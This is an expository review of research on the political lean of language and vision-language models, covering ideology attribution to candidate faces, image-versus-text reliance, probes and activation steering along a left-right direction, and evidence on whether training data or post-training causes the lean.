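Studies of models that read images usually test what politics a model attributes to other people, rather than its own. In *Demographic Biases in Political Ideology Attribution by Vision-Language Models*, Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2025) showed GPT-4o mini a Facebook campaign advert that asked for an endorsement and promised a free window sticker, but mentioned no party or policy. They changed only the candidate's face, using 40 computer-generated faces of Black and White men and women.

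The model had to place each candidate on a five-step scale from very conservative to very liberal. Lee and colleagues used four prompts and collected 50 replies per face and prompt, or 8,000 in all, in December 2024. After they removed refusals and unclear replies, the results were:

| Candidates | Liberal or very liberal | Conservative or very conservative |
|---|---|---|
| All | 44.5% | 1.4% |
| Black | 58.8% | 0% |
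| White | 30.2% | 2.9% |
| Women | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Men | 31.3% | 2.7% |

The remaining candidates, just over half of the total, were "moderate" according to the model.

Lee and colleagues then scored the labels from −2 for very conservative to +2 for very liberal. White men averaged 0.18, White women 0.64, Black men 0.67 and Black women 1.03. Being Black added 0.49 among men, and being a woman added 0.46 among White candidates. Adding both to the White men's average would give Black women 1.13. Their actual average was slightly lower, so race and gender had roughly separate effects and combining them added nothing extra.

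The researchers also expected a stronger effect for faces that people rate as more typical of their racial group (high *racial prototypicality*). The estimated difference was almost exactly zero, but it was based on only ten faces per group and had a margin of error of about a third of a point either way. The study could therefore have missed a modest difference, though probably not one nearly as large as the effect of race itself.

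The prompt affected the score more than the face in the picture did. When GPT-4o mini was asked to imagine being the person shown, its score was 0.65 higher than with a plain question or caption request.

Differences in the ideology a model attributes to candidates from different groups are evidence of stereotyping, not of the model's own ideology. A conservative campaign consultant might also guess that a Black woman running for office is liberal, because Black Americans and women vote Democratic more often than White Americans and men do. A model that gave right-wing answers on tax and immigration would show the same differences. GPT-4o mini also greatly exaggerated the real differences between groups. It didn't label a single Black candidate conservative in about 3,900 replies, though Black conservatives exist.

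The general tilt towards "liberal" looks more like the model's own lean, since even White men scored above zero, but a simpler explanation is that the model relied on the advert's tone because it had no policies to judge. In one reply it inferred a liberal outlook from the candidate's "community engagement", a reference to the window sticker. Testing the advert without a face, and its text without any picture, would separate the effect of the wording from that of the image. Whatever the cause, the result is a warning for researchers who use such models to label campaign material, because they would get different labels for otherwise identical adverts.

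Asking a model for its own comments on a political image comes closer to measuring slant. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *VISTA*, showed six vision-language models computer-generated images on 19 topics and asked neutral questions about them. They looked for cases in which a model kept giving the same message while the other models said something else:

suspicion score = uniformity of the model's answers × difference from the other models

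InternVL2 and LLaVA-1.5 were each flagged for uniformly positive answers to images about feminism. That fits a progressive lean on this topic, but the evidence is slight, since it was the only case in which InternVL2 crossed the threshold. The score also can't detect a lean that all the models share. If all six praised feminism in every answer, every suspicion score would be zero because the models wouldn't differ. Because most text models lean the same way, a method that compares models only with each other could miss most of what a left-right test is meant to find.

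### How much the picture counts

A political post often combines a picture with words, and a model could judge it from the words alone. *Exploring Vision Language Models for Multimodal and Multilingual Stance Detection* (Vasilakes, Scarton and Zhao, 2025) tested this with 1,778 posts from X. The model had to classify each post as for, against or neutral towards a target such as Donald Trump, Joe Biden or Taiwan. The researchers removed the words or replaced the picture with random noise to see which the model relied on. They also blacked out either the writing inside a picture or everything except the writing.

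The table gives results for pictures that contain text, about two thirds of the total. The scores are macro F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and gives the three answers equal weight. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | Post's words only | Picture only | Both | Picture only, writing hidden | Picture only, all but writing hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
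| Qwen2-VL | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Ovis 1.6 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Llama-Vision | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

Three of the four models did much better with the words alone than with the picture alone. Adding the picture to the words barely helped Qwen2-VL and Ovis, and it made InternVL2 worse. Llama-Vision, the exception, did badly with the words alone and improved a good deal when given both.

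Even within the picture, the first three models relied mostly on writing. Hiding the writing lowered Qwen2-VL's score by 0.18 points, while hiding everything else lowered it by 0.05, although writing covered on average only 28 per cent of a picture that contained any. The models seem to have judged a protest photograph, for example, mainly by the words on the placards. The pattern was similar when Vasilakes and colleagues translated the posts into six other languages.

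Some of this preference is reasonable, because only 46 per cent of the pictures conveyed a stance. Even a model that used both sources perfectly would rely more on the words. The set also isn't purely political, since 787 of the posts were about company mergers. The test measures how well a model recognises other people's positions, not whether the model itself leans left or right.

A better way to test whether a model relies more on the text or the image is to make the two conflict. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with everyday scenes in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*. In one scene, women play soccer on a beach while men play volleyball, and the model has to complete a sentence about what the women are playing. Without the image, "volleyball" is the more likely guess.

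Fang and colleagues looked at cases in which a model kept its wrong guess after being shown the picture. In 93 per cent of these cases, Gemma 3 4B could confirm that the right thing, such as soccer, was in the picture. When asked whether the wrong description was true, it correctly said no in only 16 per cent, compared with 60 per cent of cases where the picture had corrected its guess. So the model often recognised the relevant evidence but still followed the text. Nobody has shown that this happens with politics, but if it does, a model might accurately describe a photograph of a peaceful march and then judge the march by a caption that calls it a riot.

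*Images Amplify Misinformation Sharing in Vision-Language Models* (Plebe, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding an image made models more willing to share misinformation, by an amount that varied with the role the model was playing. A political test that includes pictures should therefore record how the model responds to the words alone, the picture alone and both together, because a score for reading images may otherwise reflect only how the model reads slogans.

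### Spoken questions

Some models take in recorded speech without first converting it to text. A voice carries information that a typed question lacks, such as the speaker's accent and apparent gender, and any of it could change the model's answer.

Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Ear of the Listener*, tested nine such models from the Gemini, Gemma 3n, Voxtral and Phi 4 families. They turned multiple-choice knowledge questions into synthetic speech in English, Chinese and Korean, using seven accents, a male and a female voice, and two orders of the answer options. Each question had up to 28 recordings.

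Accent and gender made little difference. With the options in their original order, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 80 to 82 per cent of the English questions correctly across male and female voices with American, British and Indian accents. Language mattered more, with scores of about 61 to 67 per cent in Chinese and Korean. The order of the options also mattered more, and reversing it lowered the model's score by 0.5 to 6.75 percentage points in every combination of accent and voice.

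These questions have correct answers, so the results measure reliability, not where a model falls on a left-right scale. They show that a spoken political questionnaire would need the same precautions as a typed one, especially reversing the order of the options. If option order can sway a model on a question with a correct answer, it may sway the model more on an opinion question.

The small effect of accent may not hold for political questions. The answer to a chemistry question doesn't depend on the speaker's accent, but on an opinion item a model might treat the accent as a clue to what the speaker wants to hear. Models changed their answers considerably when Törnberg and Schimmel's prompts stated the asker's politics, and a voice might have a similar but weaker effect. Testing this would require recordings of identical opinion items, read in voices that listeners associate with different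 political groups.

### The missing comparison

Most studies of left-right lean that include images have changed the task as well as the medium. Drawing a picture of government, guessing a candidate's ideology and saying whether the rich should pay more tax are such different tasks that differences in the results can't be attributed to the images. A controlled test would keep the opinion item the same and change only its form. No such test seems to exist, either comparing a text model with its vision-language version or comparing one model's responses to the same item as text, picture and speech.

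The nearest equivalent is about national values. In *ValueGround*, Wang, Leiter and colleagues (2026) used 224 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, to ask six models which of two answers was closer to the average view in a given country. The answers were text in one version and pictures in the other. Each pair of pictures showed the same scene and differed only in the detail that expressed the answer, with no writing, flags or tick marks to reveal it.

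Average accuracy was 72.8 per cent with text and 62.6 per cent with pictures. Since guessing gives 50 per cent, the models lost almost half their advantage over chance. Misreading the pictures explains only part of this, because accuracy stayed lower even when a model could match both pictures to the right answers. With picture answers, the models failed to use information about a country that they used with text answers. But the questions are about what Germans or Nigerians think, so the test doesn't show whether pictures would move a model's own answers left or right.

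Research on other kinds of question also gives reason to expect differences between text and images. *Same Content, Different Answers* (2025) presented factual questions as text, as an image or as a mixture, and found that models answered them inconsistently, with GPT-5-mini the least inconsistent. Excluding questions whose text the models had misread hardly changed the figures. In *MM-MoralBench* (2024), models made different moral judgements from pictures than from text. Strong models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with pictures, and weaker ones did worse. *Beyond Words* (2025) includes political questions from the World Values Survey, but it uses pictures to suggest a culture, not to present the question.

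A left-right version would not be hard to build. Debevc and colleagues have already tested Qwen3 8B and 32B on the Political Compass, and their vision-language counterparts, Qwen3-VL, come in the same two sizes. The full comparison would have four parts:

1. Type the items into the text model.
2. Type the same items into its vision-language version, with no picture. Any difference reflects the additional training.
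3. Show the vision-language model a picture of each typed item. Any further difference reflects the change from text to image.
4. Give a model that also accepts audio the items as text, as pictures and as recordings in several voices.

The last part could follow *XModBench* (2025), which presents the same content as text, image and audio. *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models* (2026) uses the simplest measure, which is how often a model picks a different option when the same item is presented in another form. For opinion items, researchers would have to subtract the changes that rewording alone causes.

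They would also have to rule out plain misreading. Suppose that the text model scores −2.5 on the economic axis, the vision-language model −2.0 with typed items, and the same model −1.6 with pictures of them. It would be tempting to say that pictures make the model more moderate. But if it misread a fifth of the pictures and guessed at random on those items, its expected score would be

0.8 × (−2.0) + 0.2 × 0 = −1.6

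with no change in its lean at all. Having the model copy out each item before answering would catch many of these cases, though the copying itself puts the item back into text, so it belongs in a separate conversation.

Replacing the words with scenes, as Wang and colleagues did, would be harder. Their method failed for 66 of 290 survey questions, even after human reviewers sent faulty pictures back for correction. Political items are often more abstract than questions about family life or trust. A crowded border crossing is easy to draw, but a preference for lower business taxes is much harder to show without a symbol that gives the answer away.

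## Left and right inside the network, in text and images

The tests so far examine what a model writes, chooses or draws. With open models, researchers can also examine the numbers the network computes while producing its output. A *probe* is a simple statistical model that estimates a property, such as a politician's ideology, from these numbers. It doesn't require a forced choice, and it can be used even when the model declines to answer. Researchers can try the same probe on text and images, because many vision-language models process both in one network.

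### From votes in Congress to a direction in the network

To train a probe, researchers need politicians whose positions they already know. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, developed the method for politics using a left-right score called DW-NOMINATE. Political scientists compute this score from votes in Congress, assuming that members who usually vote together are close in ideology and those who rarely do are far apart. They fit a statistical model to find the position for each member that best reproduces the recorded votes. The main dimension runs from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative).

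Kim and colleagues worked with the network's *attention heads*, small components that gather information from earlier words. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 of them, and each produces a list of 128 numbers at every token. The procedure had four steps:

1. Ask the model for a statement by a named politician, and supply the start of the reply: "In 2019, [name] said that".
2. Stop before the model writes anything, and record the output of every head.
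3. Repeat this for 552 people: the members of Congress in 2019–2021 and the president.
4. For each head, find the weighted sum of its numbers that best predicts the politicians' DW-NOMINATE scores.

If x₁ to x₁₂₈ are the head's numbers and θ₁ to θ₁₂₈ are the weights, the prediction is

predicted score = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ₁₂₈x₁₂₈

With so many weights and only a few hundred politicians, an ordinary regression could fit accidents of the sample. Kim and colleagues therefore used *ridge regression*, which penalises large weights. It chooses the weights that make this total as small as possible:

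sum over politicians of (actual score − predicted score)² + λ × (θ₁² + θ₂² + … + θ₁₂₈²)

The first part is the prediction error, the second is the penalty, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Suppose a head outputs a single number, which is −1, 0 and +1 for three politicians with scores of −0.6, 0 and +0.6. Without a penalty, the best weight is 0.6. With λ = 1, the value Kim and colleagues used, it shrinks to 0.4. The smaller weight moves the predictions closer to 0, which usually makes them more accurate for new politicians.

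They trained each probe on half the politicians and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. The best single head ranked politicians in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of about 0.85 in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B and 0.86 in Vicuna 7B, a chat model built on Llama 2. When they shuffled the scores among the politicians, the correlation dropped to about 0.15. More flexible probes did only slightly better, so a weighted sum seems to be enough. The weights define a direction in the network's activity, with liberal politicians towards one end and conservative ones towards the other.

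### Ideology, party or a familiar name

A probe could reach a high correlation by recognising little more than party. Suppose that Congress has two parties of equal size, and that every Republican has a more conservative score than every Democrat. A probe that always separates the parties but orders the members within each party at random would have a rank correlation of 0.75. If w is the rank correlation within each party, the overall figure is

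0.75 + 0.25 × w

Averaging the 32 best heads in Llama 2 gave a correlation of 0.87, which corresponds to a w of about 0.5. On these assumptions, the probe also captures who is more extreme within a party, but much less accurately than one would expect from the 0.87. Calculating the correlation separately for Democrats and Republicans would test this better.

The politician's name alone also carries much of the information. Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment and added a task with no political content, in which the model had to reverse the letters of each name. Nourji also trained probes on 695 members of the European Parliament of 1999–2004, using similar scores based on their votes. These are the rank correlations for the best head:

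| Model | Congress, political prompt | Congress, reversing names | European Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.46 |

The correlations for reversed names are close to the 0.75 that party alone could produce. A model trained on text about Elizabeth Warren may represent her politics whatever the task. European members probably appear less often in English text, and their left-right dimension may not match the American one, which could explain the weaker European results. The age of the data does not fully explain them, since probes for the US Congresses of the same years reached 0.80 to 0.87.

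Other results suggest that the probe has learned more than a list of politicians. Kim and colleagues applied it, without retraining, to prompts about 400 American news outlets, and its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 to 0.80 with published ratings of the outlets' slant. When they ran it word by word on essays about immigration and abortion, it gave liberal readings where the text described the benefits of immigration and conservative readings where the text described the problems. For 411 parties outside the United States, the correlation was lower, at 0.53. It was above 0.9 in Australia and New Zealand but negative in some other countries.

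### The same probe applied to pictures

Zhang (2026), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, took a probe trained on politicians' names in text and applied it to images. Qwen3-VL, the model used, processes visual tokens in the same layers as words. An attention head's output has the same format for a piece of a photograph as for a word, so the weights learned from text can be applied directly to images. *Line of Sight* (2025) trained probes on image tokens in another model, LLaVA-NeXT. Training on image tokens can show that a network holds information about an image, but not that it stores the information along the same direction as for text.

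Zhang showed the model each picture with a request to describe it in one sentence, then averaged the probe's scores across all visual tokens. For 550 official portraits of members of Congress, these averages correlated with DW-NOMINATE at r = 0.54, accounting for 29 per cent of the variation in ideology. Zhang then used 1,367 images that members had posted on Twitter, including rallies, graphics and memes. Averaged by member, the scores for these images correlated with DW-NOMINATE at r = 0.58, accounting for 34 per cent of the variation.

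This is good evidence that some political information from pictures lies along the direction learned from text, but it is less clear what that information is. Qwen3-VL may recognise the faces, as Zhang acknowledges. The portraits show almost the same people whose names and scores were used to train the probe, so they are not a fresh sample. If a photograph of Ted Cruz produces activity similar to that produced by his name, the probe will give it a conservative score without responding to anything conservative about the picture.

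Besides recognising politicians, the probe could use gender and race as shortcuts, because Democrats in Congress include more women and more non-white members than Republicans do. GPT-4o mini made a similar association when it rated invented Black and female candidates as more liberal. The posted images can also contain slogans and names, which vision-language models often rely on more than the rest of the picture. A stronger test would use local politicians whom the model is unlikely to recognise, hide any writing, and check whether the scores still follow ideology within each party.

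Zhang also ran the probe on 25,000 ordinary photographs from the website Unsplash. It scored pictures of city crowds, Pride symbols and public transport as liberal, and pictures of cowboys, cattle and petrol stations as conservative. These pictures don't show members of Congress, so recognising politicians can't explain the pattern. But these are selected examples, and Zhang treats them as a source of hypotheses.

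### Pushing the activity left or right

A probe only shows that information is present. To find out whether the network can use the direction, researchers *steer* the model, changing its activity while it writes:

new activity = old activity + α × σ × θ

Here θ is the list of weights from the probe, σ is how much the head's activity normally varies, and α is the strength of the push. A negative α pushes left and a positive one pushes right.

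Kim and colleagues had three models write statements on nine issues while steering them at strengths (α) from −30 to +30, and GPT-4o rated the statements' political slant. The ratings correlated with α in all three models, at 0.61 in Llama 2 and about 0.4 in Mistral and Vicuna. Steering beyond this range mostly produced incoherent text. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* reports that altering 256 attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B moved its Political Compass answers in the intended direction under all 11 English wordings. In other languages, steering made the model more likely to refuse to give a valid answer.

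The effect is less predictable when the task changes. In experiments that Zhang (2025) first published as a conference paper and then included in the thesis, three models had to label 240 short policy statements as liberal, neutral or conservative. The table shows the correlation between α and the average label, depending on how many heads Zhang altered:

| Model | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads | 96 heads |
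|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −0.98 | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.72 | −0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.88 | +0.43 | −0.55 | +0.94 | +0.83 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.67 | +0.35 | −0.99 | −0.91 | −0.81 |

According to Zhang, a negative value means that a model pushed left labelled more statements as conservative. Zhang's numeric coding of the labels would imply the reverse, but Llama 2 did label most statements as conservative when pushed left. Zhang compares this pattern to a person who moves left and starts to see the old centre as right-wing. Llama 3.1 mostly did the opposite, and Zhang suggests that post-training merged its own ideological position with its perception of bias, two things the other models keep separate.

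The table is too unstable to support that explanation. The sign of the effect in Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 depends on how many heads Zhang altered, and with 32 heads all three models have the same sign. Each correlation comes from only seven values of α, so it would have to be above about 0.75 or below about −0.75 to be statistically significant. The two values that break their model's usual pattern, −0.55 and +0.35, could be chance. The strong positive values for Llama 3.1 may still reflect a real difference from Llama 2, but the table is weak evidence about how model families represent politics. The correlations also don't measure the size of the effect, since a tiny but steady change in the labels would give a value close to 1 or −1.

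Zhang also told the models to answer as a liberal or a conservative and asked whom they would vote for in a US presidential election. When answering as liberals, all three models kept choosing Joe Biden over Donald Trump however hard Zhang steered them. When answering as a conservative, Llama 2 became more likely to choose Biden as it was steered to the right. The role-play instruction may have overridden the steering, or choosing a candidate may depend on other parts of the network's activity.

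For images, Zhang steered Janus-Pro, which generates a picture one token at a time with the same kind of network it uses for text. The steering direction again came from text. With the prompt "A politician", steering left gave the politician a softer, more relaxed expression, while steering right gave a stiffer posture and a severe look. With the prompt "Hillary Clinton" and α at −100, she appeared under spotlights in a crowd, wearing a high-collared Zhongshan suit of the kind associated with Mao Zedong. At +100, she wore a black leather jacket in a darker scene.

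A direction learned from text can therefore change a picture, but the evidence is a few examples that Zhang describes. The Clinton pictures also used more than three times the strength at which text often becomes incoherent. Steering that strongly in any direction might change clothes and lighting. To rule this out, researchers would need to test random directions at equal strength and have people rate the pictures without knowing which direction produced them. Even if the effect is specific to politics, it shows which images the model associates with left and right, and neither picture of Clinton is obviously flattering.

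### One axis for 190,491 tweets

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress from 2016 to 2023 to train probes on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each probe predicted the member's party from the activity of a whole layer. Probes on the first few layers did little better than chance, but by layer 14 they separated the parties well. Tam chose layer 18 for the steering experiments because enough layers followed it for a change to affect the generated text.

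At layer 18, the probe separated Republican from Democratic tweets with an *AUC* of 0.945, or 0.935 when Tam tested it on tweets left out of its training. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen Republican tweet gets a more Republican score than a randomly chosen Democratic one, so guessing gives 0.5. When Tam asked the model for the author's party, it was right 64.4 per cent of the time. AUC and accuracy are different measures, but the gap suggests that the network holds more partisan information than its answers show.

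The line from the average Democratic tweet to the average Republican one separated the parties with an AUC of only 0.715, and Tam concludes that partisanship occupies more than one dimension. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues also warn that a single axis can mix up different political concepts, so they probe several dimensions. A probe for party could also learn individual members' writing styles. Testing it on members whose tweets it had never seen would rule this out.

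Tam then removed or amplified the model's activity along the axis. Suppose that the activity is just two numbers, (3, 4), and that the first is the partisan one. Removing the axis gives (0, 4). The total size of the activity is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so pushing it right by 20 per cent of that size gives (4, 4). Tam used pushes of 15 to 30 per cent on 150 prompts. Some of the published completions were:

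| Start of sentence | Axis removed | Pushed left | Pushed right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare for All would | harm patient care | insure every American | be "a nightmare for taxpayers" |
| Repealing Obamacare would | cause a health crisis | be "reckless" | raise costs for sick people |
| Packing the Supreme Court would be | a disaster for democracy | a "grave threat" | a power grab by Trump, but constitutional |
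| Bernie Sanders represents | Vermont in the Senate | the progressive wing of his party | the radical left |

Tam calls the changes systematic and predictable, which fits the first and last rows. On Obamacare, however, the model opposed repeal whether it was pushed left or right. It also attacked adding seats to the Supreme Court when pushed left and partly defended it when pushed right, although some Democrats support the idea and Republicans oppose it. The model invented evidence to fit its new direction, including a quotation about Medicare for All that it attributed to the Republican congressman Mo Brooks. Its answers to some everyday questions changed too. It suggested moving to Portland and Seattle when pushed left, and to Oklahoma City and Omaha when pushed right. Its advice on cars and home energy hardly changed.

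Removing the axis did not reliably make the model neutral. The answer about Sanders became a plain description, but the one about Medicare for All was conservative. Tam considers the remaining answers, on Obamacare and the Supreme Court, left-leaning and suggests that the model's general lean may be spread across the network. But the Supreme Court answer calls the plan a disaster, which is mostly a conservative position. These examples show that removal is incomplete, but they are weak evidence that what remains leans left.

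Tam also concludes that the model adapts its answers to the user's apparent party. The steering experiments don't test this, because Tam changed the activity directly. A test would need to use messages from users with different politics, measure how far each message moves the activity along the axis, and check whether the answers change with it.

### Telling left from right without taking a side

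A network needs some representation of left and right to predict political text, whichever side its answers favour. A probe can therefore locate both ends of the scale correctly without measuring which end the model favours. Suppose that in two models a probe gives "raise the minimum wage" a score of −0.4 (left) and "cut business taxes" a score of +0.4 (right). If the first model agrees with both statements and the second agrees only with raising the minimum wage, only the second leans left on a questionnaire, even though the probe scores are identical.

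In Kim and colleagues' results, the ratings of the models' text and the probe's readings leaned in different directions. When the models wrote statements beginning "I believe that", with no steering, the ratings were on the liberal side. When they wrote general essays on the same nine issues, the probe's average reading was slightly to the right, between 0.05 and 0.14. These results don't contradict each other, because the prompts were different. The small positive readings are also weak evidence of a conservative lean, because the zero point of DW-NOMINATE comes from votes in Congress and is not necessarily neutral for an essay.

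*Persona Perspectives* (Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee, 2026) looked for a preference more directly. It placed 9,493 common words on two axes inside Llama 3.1 8B, one from liberal to conservative and one from good to bad. When the model was given no role, the two axes were unrelated (r = 0.02). When it was told to answer as a liberal Democrat, words nearer the liberal end were also closer to "good" (r = 0.75). When it was told to answer as a conservative Republican, words nearer the conservative end were closer to "good", and the link was about as strong (r = 0.79). Without a role, the model still tended to endorse liberal positions in its answers, so its lean did not depend on a general link between "liberal" and "good" in how it represented words.

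The lean was easier to detect in whole statements. Kozlowski and colleagues trained other probes to recognise true statements and acceptable actions, using only uncontroversial examples. When the prompt assigned no role, these probes classified most contested liberal claims as true or acceptable. Some of the claims were about factual matters such as climate change, so the result may partly reflect accuracy. The moral claims, on subjects such as abortion and gun ownership, are better evidence of a preference.

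Kozlowski and colleagues tested eight models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Ministral families. When the models played a liberal or a conservative, the relations between concepts also changed in much the same way in all eight, with an average correlation of 0.84 between pairs of models. Model families may therefore represent American politics more similarly than Zhang's labelling results suggest.

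Steering can't show where a model's lean comes from either. If steering strongly to the right along a political direction changes a model's questionnaire answers, that direction can affect the answers, but the model's ordinary answers may depend on something else. A better test would remove the direction and repeat the questionnaire under many wordings, with random directions removed for comparison. If removing the political direction reduced the lean, removing random directions did not, and the model still interpreted the questions correctly, that would be good evidence that the lean depends on the political direction.

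## What the differences say about training data and later tuning

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it wrote in *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) that all leading models had historically leaned left on debated topics because of "the types of training data available on the internet". On this account, the web holds more left-wing than right-wing text, and a model trained to predict web text picks up the imbalance.

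This explanation has two main alternatives. Post-training could create the lean, because the people who write example answers and rate replies have their own political views. Or developers could choose the lean deliberately, for instance by deciding which opinions a model should refuse to defend. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier work that traced the lean to political text, training for truthfulness and model size, so several causes may contribute.

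Meta reported that Llama 4 gave replies with a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3, and that refusals on debated topics fell from 7 per cent to below 2 per cent. These results complicate Meta's claim that the lean comes from internet text, because Llama 4 still learned from such text. If the figures are right, a developer can reduce the lean without giving up that text.

Outside evidence for the improvement is mixed. Llama 4 Maverick had the mildest left lean of the six models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested in April 2026, at −0.42 on their Political Compass scale, compared with −1.23 for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But in the audit by Sakhawat and colleagues, Meta's two generations of models scored within a point of each other on both axes. The starting point is also disputed, since Axios noted in *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) that Llama already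 gave the most right-wing authoritarian answers.

### Training copies of a model on partisan text

The cleanest way to test the data explanation is to train copies of one model on different political text and keep everything else the same. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) ran the first such controlled experiment in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, using two small, older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They assembled six text collections of similar size, three of news from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, and three of posts from left-wing, right-wing and non-political Reddit forums. They filtered out hateful posts so that any effect would come from ordinary political writing.

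The researchers trained each copy further on one collection and then gave it the Political Compass test. GPT-2 wrote replies to the test's statements, and another model classified them as agreeing or disagreeing. RoBERTa fills gaps in text, so the researchers left out the verb in a sentence responding to each statement and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "endorse" with those of words such as "refute".

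Training on left-leaning text generally moved the models towards the libertarian left, and training on right-leaning text moved them the other way. The largest shift came from left-wing Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa's social score from +2.97 to −3.03. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and its economic score by 0.90, while news changed them by 0.64 and 0.61. Training for longer on more partisan text did not push the model to the ends of the scale.

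So political text can cause a lean, because only the text differed between the copies. The experiment is weaker evidence of how the assistants people use today acquired theirs. Each copy finished its training on text from one political side, whereas a normal base model is trained on text from both sides mixed with nonpolitical text. Feng and colleagues also tested 14 existing models and found them in all four quarters of the Political Compass. If web text alone reliably produced a left lean, those models should have clustered on the left, although some of the scatter may be noise from models too weak to understand the statements.

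### What the training text contains

Researchers can check whether the imbalance exists in real training data only if developers publish that data. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) sampled the data behind three open models. The most useful is OLMo 3, because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, released the text for both pre-training and post-training. In the study's current version, from 2026, two language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and "neutral" includes everything that isn't political.

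| Training text | Model | Left | Right | Left documents per right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main pre-training | OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Final part of pre-training | OLMo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| Example answers | OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Preference pairs | OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |
| Pre-training | Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| Pre-training | Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |

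About 3.8 per cent of the documents in OLMo 3's main pre-training text lean left and 2.2 per cent lean right. The post-training data contain fewer political documents, but a far larger share of those lean left. The data for the older OLMo 2 follow the same pattern. In pre-training, 4.2 per cent of documents lean left and 1.5 per cent lean right, compared with 1.5 and 0.12 per cent of the example answers used in post-training.

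The labels are imperfect. On news articles that human experts had rated, the two models together recognised 59 per cent of the left-leaning articles and 75 per cent of the right-leaning ones, so they may undercount left-wing text. They also gave a partisan label to 14 per cent of the neutral articles. They must mislabel neutral text less often on ordinary web pages, since only 6 per cent of the documents in OLMo 3's main text got any partisan label. But even if they mislabelled only 2 per cent of neutral documents, those errors would account for about a third of the partisan labels.

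Ceron and colleagues checked the result by counting documents from known news outlets. In OLMo 3's main text, 1.09 per cent of documents came from left-leaning outlets and 0.20 per cent from right-leaning ones. This matches the labels, but part of the gap arises because 74 of the 94 outlets on the list count as left-leaning.

The researchers then compared the positions in the text with the positions of the models on eight issues, such as migration and the welfare state. For the text, they subtracted the documents opposing a policy from those supporting it and divided by the total:

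stance = (supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

If 75 documents support a larger welfare state and 25 oppose it, the stance is +0.5. The models responded to 239 statements from European voting advice applications. Each statement was presented in six wordings with 12 different instructions, and each combination was run 30 times, which gives 2,160 answers per statement.

The stances of OLMo 3 and Falcon 2 closely matched those in their training data. Across the eight issues, OLMo 3's base model correlated with its main pre-training text at 0.92, and the version trained on example answers correlated with those answers at 0.96. Falcon 2's correlation was 0.88. Pythia, which gave many invalid answers, had a correlation of 0.66, which is not statistically significant. OLMo 3's base model already leaned the same way politically as the tuned versions, but less strongly.

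This is the best evidence for Meta's explanation, but it is weaker than the correlations suggest. Each correlation is based on only eight data points. The pre-training collections also correlate with each other at 0.96 on average, so OLMo 3 would probably match Falcon's training text nearly as well as its own. A common cause could also produce the match. If most people favour protecting the environment, then web pages, paid raters and model answers will all tend to favour it, whether the model learned this from the pages or the raters. Ceron and colleagues report an association and don't claim it is causal. Retraining OLMo 3 with a different balance of political text would test directly whether the training text causes the match.

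### Before and after post-training

Faulborn and colleagues compared base models with their tuned versions. The 11 models they tested were four base models and five tuned ones from the Falcon, Llama 2 and Mistral families, plus GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their 89 statements came from the Political Compass and from two long-running academic surveys, the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. They presented each statement in its original form, in a paraphrase and in a version with the opposite political meaning, and paired each version with ten different openings. Three runs of each prompt on each model produced 88,110 responses, nearly all in free text.

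A classifier labelled each response as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated. For each side's statements, the researchers subtracted the share of disagreement from the share of agreement, and then combined the two results:

bias = (net agreement with the right − net agreement with the left) / 2

Suppose a model agrees with 60 per cent of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20 per cent, for a net score of 0.4. It agrees with 30 per cent of right-wing statements and disagrees with 50 per cent, for a net score of −0.2. Its bias is (−0.2 − 0.4) / 2 = −0.3, which is left of centre.

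The base models scored close to zero, and the tuned versions scored further left in all three open families. No model clearly leaned right. GPT-3.5 leaned strongly left, but GPT-4 was close to the centre.

The choice of survey changed the size of the lean more than its direction. The Political Compass made GPT-3.5 look further left than the academic items did, and it exaggerated the cultural lean of some Llama and Mistral models. Kendall's tau between the two surveys' rankings of the models was 0.60 on the cultural dimension and 0.71 on the economic one. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.60 means that 80 per cent of model pairs are in the same order in both rankings.

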